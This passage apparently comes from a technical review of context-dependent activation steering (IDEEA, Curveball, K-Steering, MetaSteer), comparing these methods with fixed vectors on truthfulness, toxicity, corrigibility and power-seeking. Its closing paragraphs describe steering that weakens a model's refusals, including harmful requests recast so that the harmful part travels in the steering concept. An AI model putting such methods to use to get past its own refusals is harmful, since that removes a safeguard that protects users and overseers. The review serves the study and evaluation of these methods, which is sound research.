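Wang and colleagues suggest that a single vector pulls the model towards its most fluent way of being truthful, which is often a refusal. In Llama 2 7B, 31 per cent of answers were refusals with fixed vectors in selected heads, and 8 per cent were with min-perp. But the fixed vector at one layer also cut refusals, from 37 per cent without steering to 15 per cent, which is about the same rate as with the nearest-cluster rule. Where and how strongly a vector acts may therefore matter as much as whether its direction varies.

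### Moving along a curve

Goodfire's *manifold steering* argues that steering in a straight line can also fail if a concept lies on a curved surface. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, and a quarter turn moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by adding (−1, 1). Adding the same vector again gives (−1, 2), which is far outside the circle, while the next quarter turn should end at (−1, 0).

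In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steer along curves using a kernel, a function that in effect maps activations into a new space with extra coordinates such as squares and products. A straight line in that space can be a curve in the original one. Suppose an activation is a single number x and the new space records x². Adding 1 in the new space moves x from 1 to 1.41, from 3 to 3.16, and from −3 to −3.16. The same step therefore changes x by an amount whose size and sign depend on where x starts.

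The method reduces the kernel space to about 20 dimensions and finds the difference between the two groups' means there. For each new token, it maps the activation into this space, adds a multiple of the difference and maps the result back. The mapping has no exact inverse, so the method estimates one from the training activations. It also restores the part of the original activation that the 20 dimensions did not capture.

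Raval and colleagues compared this with a difference-of-means vector in two small models. The table shows the largest increase in the probability of the answer that fits each behaviour, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini: fixed | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama-3.2-1B: fixed | Llama-3.2-1B: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
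| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |

In open-ended answers, the fixed vector often did better than the curved method. In Llama, it raised a judge's score for rudeness by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for the curved method, and the score for humour by 55, compared with 28. In Phi, the fixed vector also did better on humour, but the curved method did better on rudeness and sadness.

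To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues measured how much local directions vary around the global one, using corrigibility in Llama as an example. They clustered the activations for non-corrigible answers and computed a difference vector for each cluster. These vectors formed separate groups away from the global vector. They also took a small step in kernel space from every activation and mapped the result back to activation space. The cosines between the resulting changes in activation and the global direction had a two-peaked distribution with high variance.

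That spread is weak evidence that the model needs several directions. Corrigibility in Llama is the only entry in the table where the fixed vector performed best. The answer letters could also have produced the two groups. As in Braun's tests, the letter's contribution to the difference reverses when the target answer moves from A to B, which could split the differences into two groups even if corrigibility had a single direction. Raval and colleagues found clearer clusters for the multiple-choice behaviours than for the open-ended traits, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it.

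Their broader evidence for curvature also has a problem. They report that the shortest path between two activations along the learned surface is often much longer than a straight line. But they measured the path in the units of activation space and the line in the units of a compressed space learned by autoencoders. If decoding tripled every distance, the ratio of path to line would be 3 even on a flat surface.

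### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, computes a direction afresh from each activation. It first trains a small nonlinear network to recognise several behaviours from activations at one layer. It then pushes the activation in the direction that raises the network's scores for the wanted behaviours, and lowers its scores for the unwanted ones, fastest:

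h → h − α∇L(h)

Here L is the average score for the unwanted behaviours minus the average for the wanted ones, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest.

Suppose an activation is (v, c) and the score for the wanted behaviour is v·c, the product that solves exclusive-or. The gradient of this score is (c, v). At (1, 2) the method pushes along (2, 1), which raises v, and at (1, −2) it pushes along (−2, 1), which lowers v. The push on v reverses with the sign of c, which is impossible with a fixed vector. The method can also take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each, so that the path bends.

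K-Steering works only if raising the classifier's score also changes the model's behaviour, and the results raise doubts about that. Oozeer and colleagues measured success with a second classifier of the same design, trained on separate data from the model's last layer. When they steered a Llama model towards single debating styles, K-Steering raised this classifier's probability for the target style by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.02 for a fixed vector. They then used a language model to score the text for the styles where the two methods differed most. The methods scored almost the same, 0.37 for K-Steering and 0.38 for the fixed vector. Across all models and tasks, the classifier and the language model ranked the same method higher in 10 of 15 comparisons.

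Oozeer and colleagues found "no clear winner" when they applied K-Steering and the fixed vector at every layer. Over six randomly chosen pairs of debating styles, each with one style to add and one to avoid, K-Steering scored 0.75 on average and the fixed vector scored 0.78. The apparent advantage of a changing direction at one layer disappeared once the fixed vector was applied at more layers.

The same classifier can also remove a behaviour by reversing the activation's component along the gradient, much as Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component. This worked better than reversing the component along a fixed direction for six of ten debating styles, but the fixed direction worked better for most conversational tones.

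### Learning the push from instruction and concept

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, train a single intervention for thousands of concepts. They add small trainable changes, called adapters, to the weights of every attention layer. For each instruction x and concept c, the training data contain an answer that expresses the concept and one that does not, and training makes the model favour the first. The adapters then stay fixed, but their effect on the activation depends on the text:

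h(x, c) ≈ h₀(x) + α(x, c)·d(x, c)

where h₀ is the original activation, and both the strength α and the direction d can vary.

In MetaSteer, the model receives the concept in words, in the same message as the instruction. An engineer who wants an answer in Korean asks for it in that message instead of supplying a vector. MetaSteer is therefore closer to fine-tuning a model to follow written requests than to the other methods.

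Jafari and colleagues tested how closely the learned push matches a standard steering vector. For each of 150 concepts, they averaged the displacement over many instructions and computed the cosine between that average and the concept's difference-of-means vector. The alignment was closer for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes in how an argument is framed or a discussion develops.

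Jafari and colleagues warn that a low cosine shows disagreement only with this vector. Another fixed direction might still fit. The cosine also does not measure how many dimensions the displacements span.

A high cosine would not show that the push is constant, either, because averaging removes any variation across instructions. Suppose the displacement is (1, 1) for half the instructions and (1, −1) for the rest. The average, (1, 0), has a cosine of 1 with a standard vector in the same direction, even though the two displacements are perpendicular. A test of context dependence would have to compare the displacements for individual instructions with one another.

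### How strong the comparisons are

The table sets out whether each study can show that a changing direction is what helped.

| Question | IDEEA | Curveball | K-Steering | MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the fixed vector tuned as carefully? | Mostly | Doubtful in Phi | Yes, for strength | Main tests had no fixed vector |
| Did the tasks involve safety or values? | Yes | Yes | No, tones and debating styles | Partly |
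| Did the tests use new contexts? | For toxicity, prompts from another dataset | New questions from the same generator | Some questions from another dataset | Yes, new concepts and benchmarks |
| Could extra parameters or settings explain the gain? | In part | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

Wang and colleagues made the most careful comparison of steering methods on a value. They tuned each method's settings on four-fifths of the TruthfulQA test questions and scored it on the rest. The cluster methods had 45 combinations of settings, while fixed vectors in selected heads had nine. But the fixed vector at one layer had well over a hundred in some models, so a larger search does not explain the cluster methods' whole gain.

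In their single-layer tests, Oozeer and colleagues searched for each method's steering strength in the same way, keeping the largest push that left the text coherent. However, their classifier for the Llama model has roughly 850,000 weights, compared with 3,072 numbers in a steering vector at one layer.

The fixed baseline looks weakest in Curveball's results on Phi, where fixed vectors changed multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points. The same kind of vector changed open-ended traits in Phi by 61 to 90 points, and a fixed vector had worked well for corrigibility in Gemma after Hundia and colleagues searched over layers. A poor choice of layer or strength could therefore explain some of the 91-point gap on corrigibility.

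MetaSteer has about 13.6 million trained parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, and Jafari and colleagues trained it on 164,845 pairs of answers. They did not train a fixed vector for each concept on the same data, so the benefit of context dependence cannot be separated from the benefit of more training. In their own dataset, the same 142 instructions appear in both the training and test sets, paired with different concepts, so only the outside benchmarks test new instructions.

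Difference-of-means vectors, the main fixed baseline in the first three studies, are not necessarily the best fixed vectors. A fairer comparison would optimise one vector to work across all the training contexts, then test it against the input-dependent direction in contexts that neither method had used.

Simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. Wang and colleagues found that adding one fixed feature from a sparse autoencoder made 92 per cent of Llama 3 8B's responses to toxic prompts safe, compared with 85 per cent for their better rule. In their test of how the model shared money with a stranger, nearest-cluster steering raised four social traits by an average of 292 per cent, and fixed vectors in selected heads raised them by 269 per cent. A system prompt raised them by 272 per cent when it only named the trait, and by 460 per cent when it described how a person with that trait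 decides.

Wang and colleagues treat the detailed prompt as an artificial upper limit because it gives the model the criteria. But it is a real alternative for an engineer who can write those criteria down.

Prompting was also the strongest previously published method on two of Jafari and colleagues' benchmarks. MetaSteer beat it in all six models on AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a requested concept into a useful answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, MetaSteer's combined score was 1.62 out of 2, compared with 0.97 for prompting. On personality traits, prompting did slightly better than MetaSteer in three models and slightly worse in the other three.

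Jafari and colleagues also steered models towards emotions in bargaining games and checked whether their behaviour changed in the same direction as people's. MetaSteer averaged 17.8 points out of 30 across six models, and the reference prompts averaged 15.2. Choosing the direction of each change at random would score about 15, so these scores are only modest evidence of control over decisions.

For ordinary workplace values, combining directions to suit each scenario did not work better overall than Mittal and colleagues' single global vector. None of the four newer studies tested steering in a long conversation like the one about chakras, which reversed the effect of Gemma's "yes" vector and is the hardest known kind of test for a fixed vector. The case for changing the direction with the input is therefore strongest for truthful answers to single questions, though it depends on the model.

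*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a way to predict when a nonlinear method is worth trying. It compares how well the model's own output stage and a small nonlinear network can each read a concept from an activation. If the output stage reads it well, a difference of means should be enough. If only the nonlinear network does, the information is present but a fixed vector will probably fail.

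### More data, and more to check

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists the drawbacks of context-dependent steering as more complex training, less interpretability and more settings to choose. Such steering can also need much more data. A difference of means takes a few hundred examples, while Raval and colleagues generated thousands of contrasting examples for each behaviour. K-Steering needs a trained classifier, and *ORBIT* (2026) points out that this classifier works only for the set of attributes it was trained on.

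IDEEA needs no training, but it divides the examples among clusters, so it estimates each direction from fewer of them. In the earlier calculation of sampling noise, a direction estimated from 320 examples per group had a reliability of 0.91. Splitting each group into six clusters leaves about 53 examples per cluster, and the reliability falls to 0.62 if the spread within each cluster is as large as before. Some of the differences between cluster directions would then be noise.

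Wang and colleagues found that making their method more flexible can lower its score. When they dropped the fixed pairing of negative and positive centres and let each activation choose the nearest of each separately, the TruthfulQA score fell in all six models, by 0.033 on average. Letting the number of clusters differ between heads and groups lowered it by a further 0.041.

A method fitted to several contexts may also fail in a new one. The nearest-cluster rule always returns a direction, even when the activation is far from every centre. If a conversation moves an activation close to the wrong cluster, the method will apply that cluster's direction at full strength. A classifier's gradient has the same weakness, because training does little to determine its slope far from the examples. Steering can also create the problem. Wang and colleagues note that changing early attention heads alters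 the activations that later heads receive, so the clusters may no longer fit them.

An engineer can inspect a fixed vector before using it and remove the part that weakens refusal, as Li and Kasneci did. IDEEA can have up to 576 directions in Llama 2 7B, six in each of 96 heads, and it selects among them separately in each head. An engineer could check each direction individually and still miss a harmful combination.

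K-Steering and MetaSteer provide no complete list of directions to check, so the engineer has to run the model on many inputs. Jafari and colleagues did this with 100 harmful requests. They rewrote each request as a harmless instruction and moved the harmful part into the steering concept. They found that their method could weaken refusals in some contexts.
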